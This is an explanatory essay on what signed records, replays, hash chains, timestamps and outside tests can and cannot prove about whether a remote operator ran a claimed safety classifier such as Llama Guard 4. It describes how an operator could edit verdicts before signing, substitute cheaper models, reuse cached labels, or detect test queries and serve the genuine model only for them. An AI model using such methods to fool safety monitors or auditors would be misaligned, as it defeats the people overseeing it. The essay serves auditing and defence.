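# Proving that a third-party machine ran the safety classifier it says it ran

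## A safety-classifier run on someone else's machine

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, often with a score or a category of harm. Researchers and auditors use classifiers to measure how often a language model gives harmful answers, since reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. The classifier often runs on another company's computer, so whoever publishes the result has the labels but only that company's word about which model produced them. Signed records, outside tests, repeated runs, hardware and cryptographic proofs can each provide evidence for part of the company's claim, but not all for the same part, and they are easily confused.

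The evaluator relies on the classifier's labels to report a safety result. The operator controls the machine and says the classifier ran on it.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the pattern that a safety-classifier run follows. A benchmark puts potentially harmful requests to a target model, a second model labels each response as harmful or not (the response's verdict), and the share of harmful responses becomes the headline figure. In Zhang's experiment, six models answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4-6, a general-purpose model with a classification prompt, then labelled the answers through AWS Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service.

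### The classifiers and where they run

Llama Guard 4, from Meta, is a typical open classifier. Anyone who accepts the licence can download its weights, the 12 billion numbers that make up the trained model. It is a language model that generates its verdict as text. In the example on Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the input is a question about making a bomb and the output is "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons in a list of 14 hazard categories. Ordinary software prepares the input and reads the verdict. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, describes these steps for the earlier Llama Guard 3. The software wraps the prompt, and optionally the response, in a template that lists the hazard categories, runs the model, and searches the generated text for the word "unsafe", without producing a score.

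Other open classifiers do return scores. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model whose input includes a yes/no question about the content ("Does this content promote violence?"). The software takes the model's raw values z for the tokens "yes" and "no", computes the score exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)), and counts the item as a violation if the score is above 0.5. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that gives an unsafe probability for every token of a response and flags the response if one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two open models that reason from a user-supplied policy before labeling content. Lenin and colleagues compare their classifier with these and with Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard,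 a fair sample of an evaluator's options in 2026. Some newer classifiers also explain their labels. *TRACE* (2026) lists Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which adds a risk category and an explanation to the label.

Evaluators use other people's machines mostly because of hardware. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current classifiers have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take on the order of seconds per item on an ordinary processor. Llama Guard 4 is larger than that. At three seconds each, 10,000 responses take more than eight hours. A rented graphics processor (GPU) is faster, and so is a hosted endpoint, where a company keeps the model loaded and charges by the token. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page lists $0.18 per million tokens, so 10,000 responses would cost $1.80 if each response and its template came to 1,000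 tokens.

Outsiders cannot run a closed classifier themselves because they don't have its weights. Lenin and colleagues point out, for example, that there are no public weights for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a frontier model's output as it streams.

The operator may also be a chain of companies. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) got verdicts from Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other hosts. Vercel, on its *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B* page, offers to route requests across multiple providers. An evaluator who buys from such a service may not know whose machine ran the classifier, and the service's own staff may have to look it up.

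### The example, and what a signature is

Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 responses from a model under test to an operator, who returns a verdict on each. 200 of the verdicts are "unsafe", so the evaluator publishes a rate of 2.0%, along with a frozen capture. This is a signed file that contains the inputs, the classifier's raw outputs and the settings of the run. The settings include the classifier's name, say Llama Guard 4, and a hash of its weights.

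A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The holder of a private key can produce a digital signature of the hash, which anyone with the matching public key can check. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) writes a record and its signature as a pair A = (R, σ), where R is the record of a run and σ = Sign(Hash(R)).

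The weights hash inside the capture, unlike the hash of the capture itself, is text that somebody wrote into the settings. Anyone can download Llama Guard 4's weights and compute their hash without loading the model. The hash also covers only part of what determines a verdict. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, points out that a model consists of several files, including configuration and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), and recommends signing a manifest that lists a hash for each file. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for reproducible local runs, stresses that a matching hash is only as good as the source of the expected value.

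A third party with the capture can either replay the run or re-run it. A replay recomputes the reported results from the saved outputs by parsing each one, applying the threshold if there is one, counting the "unsafe" verdicts and dividing by 10,000. It doesn't use the classifier and takes seconds on a laptop. A re-run puts the same inputs through the classifier again and compares the new verdicts with the old ones, which requires the weights, the settings and usually a GPU.

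"Attestation" has two meanings in this field. CoSAI uses it for a claim signed by an identified person or organisation, for example that a model has a given test score. The signature ties the author to the claim but remains valid even if the claim is false, and the remedy is then to trust that author less. In the hardware usage, which Jin and colleagues explain, the signing key belongs to the processor or the cloud platform, and the signed statement contains a hash of the software loaded into an isolated part of the machine (a trusted execution environment, or TEE). Here, "signed attestation" means the first kind and "hardware attestation" the second.

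It also matters who signs the example's capture. If the operator signs, the signer was present at the run but has something to hide if the run was not as described. If the evaluator signs a file received from the operator, even an honest, well-respected evaluator knows first-hand only that the file arrived. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* makes a proposal that depends on R being the record of an execution that the signing service itself observed in a sealed session. An evaluator who signs a file from elsewhere uses the same cryptography but has not observed the run.

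### Four claims about one run

Someone who points to the signed capture and says that the result is verified could mean any of four things.

The integrity claim is that the capture has not changed since somebody signed it. If someone then changes one "unsafe" to "safe" in the signed file, the claim fails and the hash no longer matches.

The derivation claim is that the reported results follow from the capture. It has to include the counting rule, because the results depend on how unreadable outputs are counted. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 raw outputs were "unsafe" verdicts and 460 contained no readable verdict, the 4.6% rate that Zhang encountered. Zhang excluded unreadable items, which here would give 200 out of 9,540, or 2.1%. The *Llama Guard* software treats any output without the word "unsafe" as safe, which would give 2.0%. The same library's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page describes counting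 unreadable outputs as violations, which would give 660 items, or 6.6%. If the evaluator claims to have excluded unreadable items but reports 2.0%, the derivation claim is false, even if the signature is valid.

Integrity and derivation both concern the file. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which builds hash-linked archives of hardware benchmarks, states that an audit establishes only that the archive is intact and consistent, and that the guarantees assume nobody has physically tampered with the machine that produced it. The other two claims concern the machine and the model.

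The verdict claim is that the named classifier, under the stated settings, gives these verdicts on these inputs. It fails if the operator used Llama Guard 3 in place of Llama Guard 4 and some labels came out differently. The claim does not cover whether the labels are correct, so it can hold for all 10,000 items while hundreds of the labels are wrong. In Meta's in-house English test, averaged over hazard categories, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Jin and colleagues report that on user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 59% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes the same distinction for grant reviews, since proof that the approved model ran does not show whether the model is any good.

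The execution claim is that the stated machine ran the named classifier at the stated time and produced these verdicts. Suppose the operator classified the same 10,000 responses in March, kept the labels, and sent them again in June with a new date. Each verdict is what Llama Guard 4 gives, so the verdict claim holds, but the execution claim is false because the classifier did not run in June. The verdict claim is enough for a reader who only wants the 2.0% to be right, but a customer or regulator who wants to know that the operator actually screens what it is paid to screen also needs the execution claim to be true.

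### How a run can differ from its description

Many mismatches can happen without bad intent, and the prompt template is probably the easiest thing to get wrong. An operator may send the classifier only the response when the description specifies both the prompt and the response, or may use the category list from an older version. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard take the policy as part of the input, so changing the policy changes the test. Zhang kept the judge model fixed and tried twelve prompts expressing the same definition of harm, and the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The judge's weight hash would have been the same for all twelve prompts. Zhang's judge was a general-purpose model, and a classifier trained on one fixed template may be more or less sensitive to wording.

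Operators also quantise weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Meta publishes Llama Guard 4 at 16 bits per weight, or about 24 gigabytes. An 8-bit copy is half that size and fits on a cheaper GPU. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of hosts that serve a different model from the one they advertise, warns that such changes may inadvertently affect a model's safety behaviour. DeepInfra lists its Llama Guard 4 endpoint as bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Meta uses, but this is the host's own description.

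Versions can also change under a stable name. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations* (2026) announced that requests for the chat model Kimi K2.5 would go automatically to Kimi K2.6 from May 30, 2026. Databricks' *Retired models policy* describes a similar redirection from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro between March 26 and June 7. Providers also retire classifiers. Groq has a deprecation entry for Llama Guard 4 dated March 5, 2026. During a redirection, an evaluator whose software logs the requested model name would record the old name in the capture and wrongly believe that the old model had run. The change can affect many verdicts. On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 4's false positive rate was 3 percentage points lower than Llama Guard 3's. Over 10,000 safe responses of similar difficulty, that would be a difference of 300 verdicts, more than all the "unsafe" verdicts in the example.

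A changed threshold is even harder to detect, because the model and its raw scores stay the same. The usual threshold is 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B did best at around 0.1, on a measure that combines missed harm with false alarms. An operator who lowers the threshold to 0.1 has arguably improved the classifier, but it will also flag more responses, so its flag rate can't be compared with one computed at 0.5.

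A provider can save computing time by returning a cached verdict when the same input comes back. If nothing else has changed, this undermines only the execution claim. A provider can also use caching to deceive testers. Cai and colleagues describe one that recognises likely test questions, answers them with the genuine model or its cached answers, and uses a cheaper model for everything else.

Running that cheaper model is the simplest case of substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, or another developer's model. Cai and colleagues give cost and load as motives. When the requested model is busy, an operator may send requests to a less busy variant. This can be well-intentioned, but it still invalidates the evaluator's figure if nobody discloses it. In a safety evaluation, the operator may also want the rate to be low, a motive that ordinary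 API customers seldom have to consider.

Instead of using another model, an operator with that motive can run the right classifier with the right template, weights and threshold, then change verdicts before anyone hashes the capture. If the true count was 300, editing 100 lines lowers the reported rate from 3.0% to 2.0%.

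## What a signature and a successful replay prove

A reader who doubts the evaluator's 2.0% can download the signed capture and check it without a GPU or a copy of Llama Guard 4:

1. Obtain the signer's public key and use it to check the signature on the hash.
2. Hash the downloaded file and compare the result with the signed hash.
3. Read a verdict from each of the 10,000 raw outputs, apply the stated counting rule and compute the rate. If 200 outputs are "unsafe" and all are readable, this gives 2.0%.
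4. Compare the computed rate with the published one.

A valid signature and a matching hash establish the integrity claim, and a matching rate establishes the derivation claim.

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) specifies twelve steps for verifying signed records of what an AI agent did. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that one person has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires in January 2027.

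Anyone can create a key pair, sign a fake capture in the operator's name and publish the public key next to it, and the signature will be valid. The draft therefore requires a verifier to report which key it used and where it found that key. Unless the reader already knows which key to expect, a pass means only that the file is consistent with the key that came with it. Each record also contains a fingerprint of its signing key, so a verifier can detect a later swap of the published key.

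A hash depends on exact bytes. Two programs can store the same verdicts with the fields in different orders and get different hashes, so Msebenzi prescribes one canonical layout. Verifiers must also reject a file that has the same field twice. If an item had two "verdict" fields, one program might read "unsafe" and another "safe", and both would report success.

Verification has three possible results. VALID means every check passed. INVALID means the verifier found the key but the record failed against it, for example because the signature was wrong. UNVERIFIABLE means the verifier could not finish, perhaps because the key server was down or a record was missing. The draft forbids software from merging INVALID with UNVERIFIABLE because the remedies differ. If the key was unreachable, the reader may only have to try again later.

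### A second history of the same file

Now suppose that Llama Guard 4 flags 300 of the 10,000 responses. The operator runs a script that replaces 100 of the "unsafe" outputs, including their category codes, with "safe". The operator then saves the capture with the correct settings, hashes it and signs it. The file is byte-for-byte identical to the one an honest operator would have produced if the classifier had flagged only the other 200.

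The four checks give the same results for the honest file and the edited one. They catch the edit only if it comes after the signing:

| Check | Classifier flagged 200 | Flagged 300, 100 changed before signing | Flagged 300, 100 changed after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the signed hash | passes | passes | passes |
| File hash against signed hash | passes | passes | fails |
| Recomputed rate | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
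| Comparison with the published 2.0% | passes | passes | passes |

The operator doesn't even need a classifier. A keyword filter can produce 10,000 outputs in the right format, and the checks will pass again.

A likelihood ratio expresses how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

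LR = P(checks pass | the classifier ran and gave these verdicts) / P(checks pass | the verdicts were made up)

An operator who can write anything into the capture can make the checks pass whether or not the verdicts are genuine. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1. By Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so odds of 9 to 1 that the verdicts were genuine are still 9 to 1 after a flawless verification. A longer key or a stronger hash function would not change this, because both make it harder for outsiders to forge the operator's signature, and the operator already has the key.

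The ratio can move away from 1 if the forger is careless. A keyword filter might label a detailed bomb recipe "safe" because the recipe contains none of the listed words, and a reader who looks through the responses could become suspicious. But such an error is weak evidence of forgery, since Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of unsafe outputs in Meta's English test. Someone who edits 100 borderline cases can hide them among the classifier's own errors.

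The two histories also differ on whether Llama Guard 4, given the same inputs, weights and settings, flags about 200 responses or about 300. The capture contains the inputs, so the reader could in principle find out by running the classifier on them. A replay doesn't run the classifier. It starts from the saved outputs, which are the part the operator changed.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *CLAIMRECEIPT*, an unreviewed preprint about evaluations of AI agents, reach the same point from a definition. Let τ be everything that happened in a run, c(τ) whether a claim is true of that run, and φ(τ) the evidence that somebody kept. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for any two possible runs,

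φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Evidence is sufficient for a claim only if any two runs that leave the same evidence agree on whether the claim is true. The honest run and the edited run leave the same capture, but the verdict claim is true of only one of them, so the capture is not sufficient for that claim. A better verification program would not help, because it would receive the same bytes in both cases. The derivation claim is true of both runs, so this pair does not show that the capture is insufficient for it.

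Zhu and Chang apply the definition to simulated hotel sales between buyer and seller agents. They consider twelve claims, such as how much the buyer gained or whether two groups of runs followed the same protocol. A generic signed receipt was sufficient for none of the claims, a receipt that revealed the buyer's private details was sufficient for six, and their full format was sufficient for all twelve.

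The perfect score depends on where the replay starts. In 600 of Zhu and Chang's 1,392 historical records, the seller was a deterministic script, so the verifier could replay its decisions from the beginning. The other 792 came from experiments with language models. For those, the verifier started from the recorded offer and recomputed what followed, and all 792 matched. Zhu and Chang do not claim that calling the model again would produce the same text, and they say no receipt can settle "external truth". Replaying a safety classifier's capture is limited in the same way, because it takes the model's raw outputs as given.

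### The weight hash

The weight hash in the capture is only text in the settings, but a reader can still compare it with the hash of Meta's files. A mismatch might mean that the operator used a quantised copy or an older version and recorded this honestly.

A matching hash is less informative than a mismatch, because the operator can obtain the right hash without running the model. Even an honest operator's software may have hashed the right file on disk while another process served requests from a different one. The signature makes later changes to the hash detectable, but it doesn't show that the hashed model produced the outputs. If the classifier is closed, outsiders can't compare the hashes at all.

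*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) describes an archive that shows this problem clearly. In this unreviewed preprint, an independent researcher trained an image classifier and tested ways of deciding when to trust its predictions. The archive contains the saved predictions and scores, the configuration, and lists of which images were used for which purpose. An audit script used these files to recompute the error bounds for all 315 candidate decision rules and the test results of the 30 selected ones. This thorough replay would catch most mistakes in the analysis.

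The archive also contains a SHA-256 hash of the checkpoint, the file with the trained weights. The checkpoint itself is missing, so nobody can recompute the hash from the archive, which is why Gogulapati calls the hash "reported metadata". If the checkpoint were added, a reader could confirm that the hash matches it, but would still have to run the model to check whether it produces the saved predictions.

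Similarly, Gogulapati concedes that the saved files can't fully establish that the decision rules were final before the test images were used. The protocol kept the images aside until then so that a researcher couldn't choose rules that happened to do well on the test. A capture also can't show when an operator chose a classifier's threshold. An operator who tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept 0.5 because its rate was the most convenient can produce the same capture as one who chose 0.5 in advance.

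### Auditing saved outputs without the original system

When a larger project reports an "audit", it can be unclear how much of the work was a replay. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from the company Havenlon, studied Open Policy Agent and Cedar, two policy engines, which are programs that decide whether a requested action complies with a set of rules. The company built further checks around the engines and tried 72 scenarios on each, producing 144 records. Of these, 120 are marked as having run the engine, and the other 24 come from runs that stopped before reaching it.

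A later audit checked the archive offline, without starting either engine. It could check whether the recorded engine decisions led to the recorded final results, but it could not observe the engines making those decisions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the logs and checksums are no substitute for a fresh observation of the original processes. The mark on the 120 records is the same kind of evidence as the weight hash, since a program wrote each into a file and the audit read it there.

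One of their experiments resembles the forged capture. They simulated a faulty engine that permitted an action the rules forbade. The surrounding checks tested whether the right rules and the right request had gone in, but did not evaluate the rules again, so they could not correct the decision.

The archive also shows how a replay can miss an error. Wang and colleagues compared their main program with a separately written reference program. A later review found that both had the same defect and could approve an otherwise valid payment request that was missing a required field. None of the 72 scenarios had exposed this. In a safety evaluation, two scripts might both count an empty output as "safe" when the stated rule excludes it, and the recomputed rate would then match the published one. So readers who want to test the derivation claim should write their own parser from the stated rule,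 because rerunning the operator's script mostly tests whether the script still works.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, proposes a certificate for a rented GPU that a verifier can check without a GPU. The customer runs a small program that measures how long each of the chip's processing units takes to read from different parts of memory. The delays form a pattern that differs between chips. On an Nvidia B200, for example, the 148 units fall into two groups of 74, and reading across the divide takes 30 clock cycles longer. An older V100 has no such divide.

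Software reduces the raw timings to a short summary S and puts the hash of S into the certificate, together with hashes of the program and its configuration. The verifier again performs a replay, recomputing these hashes and applying a decision rule to S. Someone who knows what a B200's pattern looks like could type suitable numbers into S, hash them and issue a certificate that passes. The customer who ran the program therefore has more reason to believe the result than a third party who receives only the certificate.

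The certificate's evidence about location is stronger, because the issuer does not control all of it. Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a short response time limits how far away the machine can be. After they discarded one probe with an impossible reading, 168 probes placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The certificate includes the number of the public measurement, which a third party can use to fetch the data from RIPE and repeat the calculation. To pass this check with a false location, a forger would have to mislead the probes or alter RIPE's records, as well as write a file. The likelihood ratio for the claimed location can therefore be well above 1, but this doesn't help identify the classifier.

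### Hash chains, transparency logs and timestamps

An operator can add several kinds of protection to a plain signature, all of which concern the order of records or changes made to them after some point.

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it. If the operator made one record per verdict and somebody deleted record 4,000, the hash in record 4,001 would not match record 3,999, which would now come before it. In Msebenzi's format, each record also contains its position and a session identifier, so moving it to another position or another run would make a check fail.

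The operator, however, can rebuild the chain. Changing one verdict means recomputing every later hash and signature, which an ordinary computer can do quickly for 10,000 records. In the preprint *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who are on the staff of the vendor Aurite AI, admit that an operator with access to both their product's database and its signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had kept an earlier export could then detect the change from the chain. An evaluator can therefore ask for the records in batches during the run and keep each batch to compare with the final chain.

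An operator could also keep two chains for the same run and show one to the evaluator and the other to a regulator. Each chain would be consistent, and neither recipient could tell from the file alone that the other chain existed. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public, append-only list, usually run by a separate organisation, that can provide proof that it contains a particular entry. If the operator submits the last hash of the chain, everyone can check that they hold the same version. Msebenzi forbids operators from describing a record logged this way as attested by a third party, because the log "records nothing about the action". The log contains a hash that the operator sent, and nobody can tell from that hash whether the verdict was invented.

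A timestamp inside the capture is whatever time the operator's software wrote there. Under the IETF draft, a verifier must not treat it as evidence of when something happened, and checks only that the times don't run backwards by more than a permitted clock error. A timestamp from an outside service is much better evidence. The operator sends the service a hash, and the service returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. OpenTimestamps goes further and ties the hash to an entry in the Bitcoin blockchain, which nobody can realistically backdate.

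Such a timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain time, but not how long before then it was created. The operator who classified the responses in March and sent the labels again in June can get a genuine June timestamp for them. To show that a file is recent, the operator has to include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a nonce, a random value that the evaluator sends on the day. Even then, the operator could paste the nonce into a new file beside the old labels.

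Timestamps are more useful when the operator has to commit to something before the run. Zhu and Chang did this for a separate set of 30 simulated sales. They signed a list of all planned runs together with the analysis rules, obtained an outside timestamp at 08:13:20.192, and five milliseconds later issued the first permission to start a run. Each run had to end in a signed receipt. The verifier passed the full set of 30 receipts, but reported that coverage was inconclusive when they withheld one as a test.

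In a safety evaluation, this would stop the operator from classifying 20,000 responses and handing over only the 10,000 with the lowest rate, or from trying three thresholds and reporting only one, at least for runs that went through the committed process. In Zhu and Chang's test, the receipts added only 0.021% to the model's running time and took up 9.9 kilobytes per transaction, or about 99 megabytes for 10,000 verdicts.

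Requiring the operator to send a hash of each verdict to an outside log within a second of receiving the response would not stop the edit in the example. A person would have no time to pick out borderline cases, but a script between the classifier and the log could change every third "unsafe" to "safe". This would reduce the number of "unsafe" verdicts from 300 to 200, and the log would contain hashes of the altered verdicts from the start. Zhu and Chang list a false but consistent record among the problems that no receipt system can detect. They also note that one operator held the keys for every role in their prototype, so the party that runs the experiment and the party that issues the permissions were separate only in the software.

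### Records described as proof of a run

People who market or rely on signed records sometimes overlook these limits. *Signed evidence*, a documentation page from the software company Akka, describes a feature for red-team runs, in which testers attack an AI system to see whether it misbehaves. Every run produces a signed bundle in a standard envelope, with the outcome of each attempt, the version of the test data, the name of the target model, the identifier and version of each evaluator, and a hash of the final report. According to the page, compliance reviewers read the attestation in the bundle "as proof the run happened", and customers can give the bundle to an auditor as it is.

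The auditor can establish that somebody with the signing key produced this account of a run. Akka says the key is the one the customer's build process uses for its own software releases, so the signer is the organisation whose system was tested. The signature protects reasonably well against an outsider, or an employee who wants to improve the results but has no access to the build system, but not against the organisation itself, which could alter the software or feed it invented outcomes.

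The software makes the bundle automatically at the end of a run, so if nobody has interfered with the software, a bundle proves that a run took place. The signature doesn't show whether anyone interfered, so the auditor needs other evidence. Hardware attestation is meant to provide it.

Other tools leave a wider gap between the run and the signature. *Verifiable Evaluation*, the documentation for insidellms, a small open evaluation tool, describes one command that creates attestations from the folder of a completed run and another that signs them. Anyone who can write to the folder could edit the results before the attestations are created, and the later verification would still succeed. CoSAI warns about the same kind of gap in model training, where an insider could change a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. For a classifier,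 this would mean signing each output as the model produces it. A dishonest employee would then have less time to change the output, but an operator who controls the software could still change it before it is signed.

The IETF draft states its guarantee more carefully. Msebenzi writes that changes after signing are detectable and that "dishonesty at signing time is not". A record in this format makes no claim about which model, prompt or software produced an action. It has a field for the software's name and version, but the draft treats this as a self-description with no cryptographic weight. One of the draft's six test files is a valid record that Msebenzi signed and then altered, and any conforming verifier has to reject it. The same verifier would return VALID for a record that was false when the operator signed it.

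So if the operator in the example used this format, both the honest capture and the edited one would be VALID. If someone changed the verdicts after signing, the result would be INVALID or UNVERIFIABLE, depending on which check reached the change first.

### Who answers for a false record

A defender of signed records can accept all of this and still value signatures. Most commerce depends on statements that the recipient can't check at the time. If a signed statement later turns out to be false, the signer can't deny having made it or claim that its contents were different, and may lose customers or face a lawsuit.

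In CoSAI's justification for its recommendations, the consumer first decides whether to trust a particular signer, then checks the signature, and then believes the content. CoSAI sorts signed claims about models into three kinds, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim is that a model has a certain hash, a provenance claim is that it resulted from process P with inputs I, and a property claim is that it has some property, such as a test score.

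The example's evaluator needs all three kinds of claim. The integrity claim is that the capture has a certain hash, which a reader can confirm by computing the hash. The provenance claim is that the verdicts came from running Llama Guard 4 on the 10,000 responses. The property claim is that the model under test gives harmful answers 2.0% of the time, and it depends on the provenance claim. The reader has to take A's word for the provenance and property claims, because the signature shows only that A made them. CoSAI is open about this, since its scheme begins with the decision to trust A.

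A signature can still shift the odds if dishonest operators are more reluctant to sign than honest ones. Suppose the evaluator asks for a signed statement that Llama Guard 4 ran on these inputs and that nobody changed its outputs. To use invented percentages, if 95% of honest operators would sign but only half of dishonest ones would because the rest fear exposure, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. Odds of 9 to 1 that the operator is honest would rise to about 17 to 1. If dishonest operators feel safe and sign just as readily, the ratio is 1 again. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages.

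The value of accountability therefore depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered, and the four checks at the start of this section can't detect an edit made before signing. Detecting one takes other evidence, such as an employee's testimony, an inspection of the machine or a new run of the classifier. The signature makes that evidence more damaging. If a re-run flags 300 responses, the operator has to explain 100 specific signed verdicts, whereas without a signature it could say that the evaluator had mixed up the files. Evaluators can take advantage of this by choosing which items to test only after the operator has signed.

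None of this works if only the evaluator signs, because the operator hasn't promised anything. The evaluator should at least get the operator's signature on the capture and publish it with the results.

Records of how a program was built pose a similar problem. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used specification, assigns these records build levels based on how hard it is for the developer to falsify them. At level 1, a record exists but may be easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps that the developer controls.

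An operator who owns the machine, runs the classifier and holds the signing key is roughly at level 1, whatever the file format. Reaching a higher level would require a signer that the operator can't instruct, such as an independent service that runs the classifier itself, or a processor that signs a hardware quote after the operator's software has bound the record to it.

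## Testing a remote classifier from the outside

An evaluator who can't look inside the operator's machine can still send it inputs and study the answers. Most research on this approach concerns chat models. Cai and colleagues analysed how a host that substitutes a model could avoid detection, for example by quantising the original, sending only a random share of requests to a substitute, or returning less information with each answer.

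### Audits of hosted models

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran them, and each was supposed to serve one of four Llama models whose weights Meta publishes. The researchers collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts and compared them with answers from Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints gave detectably different answers. The answers from one company's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different developer's model, did. Endpoints from three companies passed every test, including those from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, as the paper discloses.

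More recent audits have concentrated on resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied services that sell closed models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds which known model gives the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was the wrong model. Two resellers' GPT-5, for instance, resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But some mismatches don't look like cost-cutting, since one reseller's GPT-4o mini matched the more expensive GPT-4o and another's GPT-5 mini matched the more expensive GPT-5.

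*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an endpoint runs the advertised model by asking it about obscure numerical facts. When a model barely knows a fact, it often gives the same answer every time, sometimes a wrong one, and other models give that answer less often. The auditor collects a few hundred such questions, stores the genuine model's answers, and measures how often that model later contradicts them. The auditor then counts how often the suspect endpoint contradicts the same answers. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted itself on 4.3% of questions, while the model sold under that name on one reseller's platform contradicted the stored answers on 47.9%. Across six platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed, and six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models. In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms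 on 16 genuine endpoints.

The number of real mismatches among the 11 that Zhang and colleagues found depends on LLMmap's false-alarm rate, for which two teams got very different figures. Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three honest and three with a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed 5% of the substitutions. When Fang and colleagues ran the same program on 16 genuine endpoints, it raised five false alarms, or 31%. Among 24 honest endpoints, a 3% rate would produce about one failure, and a 31% rate seven or eight. The likelihood ratio of a failed test is about 32 (0.95 / 0.03) at the lower rate, but only about 3 at the higher. LLMmap correctly identified all eight official endpoints in Zhang and colleagues' audit, which favours the lower rate, and Fang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

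These failure rates probably overstate the risk with an operator who has signed a contract. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found. The 2024 audit covered large, reputable companies, but it is too old to be strong evidence of what those companies serve now.

### Substitution, quantisation and configuration

When an endpoint fails the test, the auditor knows that its answers differ from the reference answers but not why. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, concede that a test of this kind can't tell a substituted model from an undisclosed tool or another change in the host's software. They ask the endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Five such questions, asked 250 times in total, cost under five cents.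 The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it could also flag the right model if the host had overridden the requested settings.

Fang and colleagues measured how common these false alarms are. They ran five genuine endpoints under six ordinary configurations each, varying the role prompts, temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words) and background documents. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29 of the 30 combinations, and LLMmap flagged 19. Fang and colleagues' method flagged none and still caught all 60 substitutions under the same configurations.

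Whether those 29 are false alarms depends on the claim being tested. Gao and colleagues designed their test to detect any change in the answers, and the answers had changed. This sensitivity is useful with a safety classifier because the verdict claim covers the settings as well as the weights. An operator who puts an old category list in the template has made the claim false, but the evaluator would be wrong to accuse that operator of swapping the model.

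A model can fail a test for a trivial reason. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran Gao and colleagues' test on a hosted Mistral model, and the model failed every time. The host was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the failure rate fell to 21%, not far above the 14% for a genuine copy on another GPU.

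Zhang and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are harder to explain. LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet on medical exam questions, the official endpoint got 84% right and the resellers about 37%, and the resellers' answers agreed with the official ones only half the time. The three resellers' agreement rates were almost identical, so a common supplier or setting seems likely, but Zhang and colleagues say they can't determine the cause from the scores.

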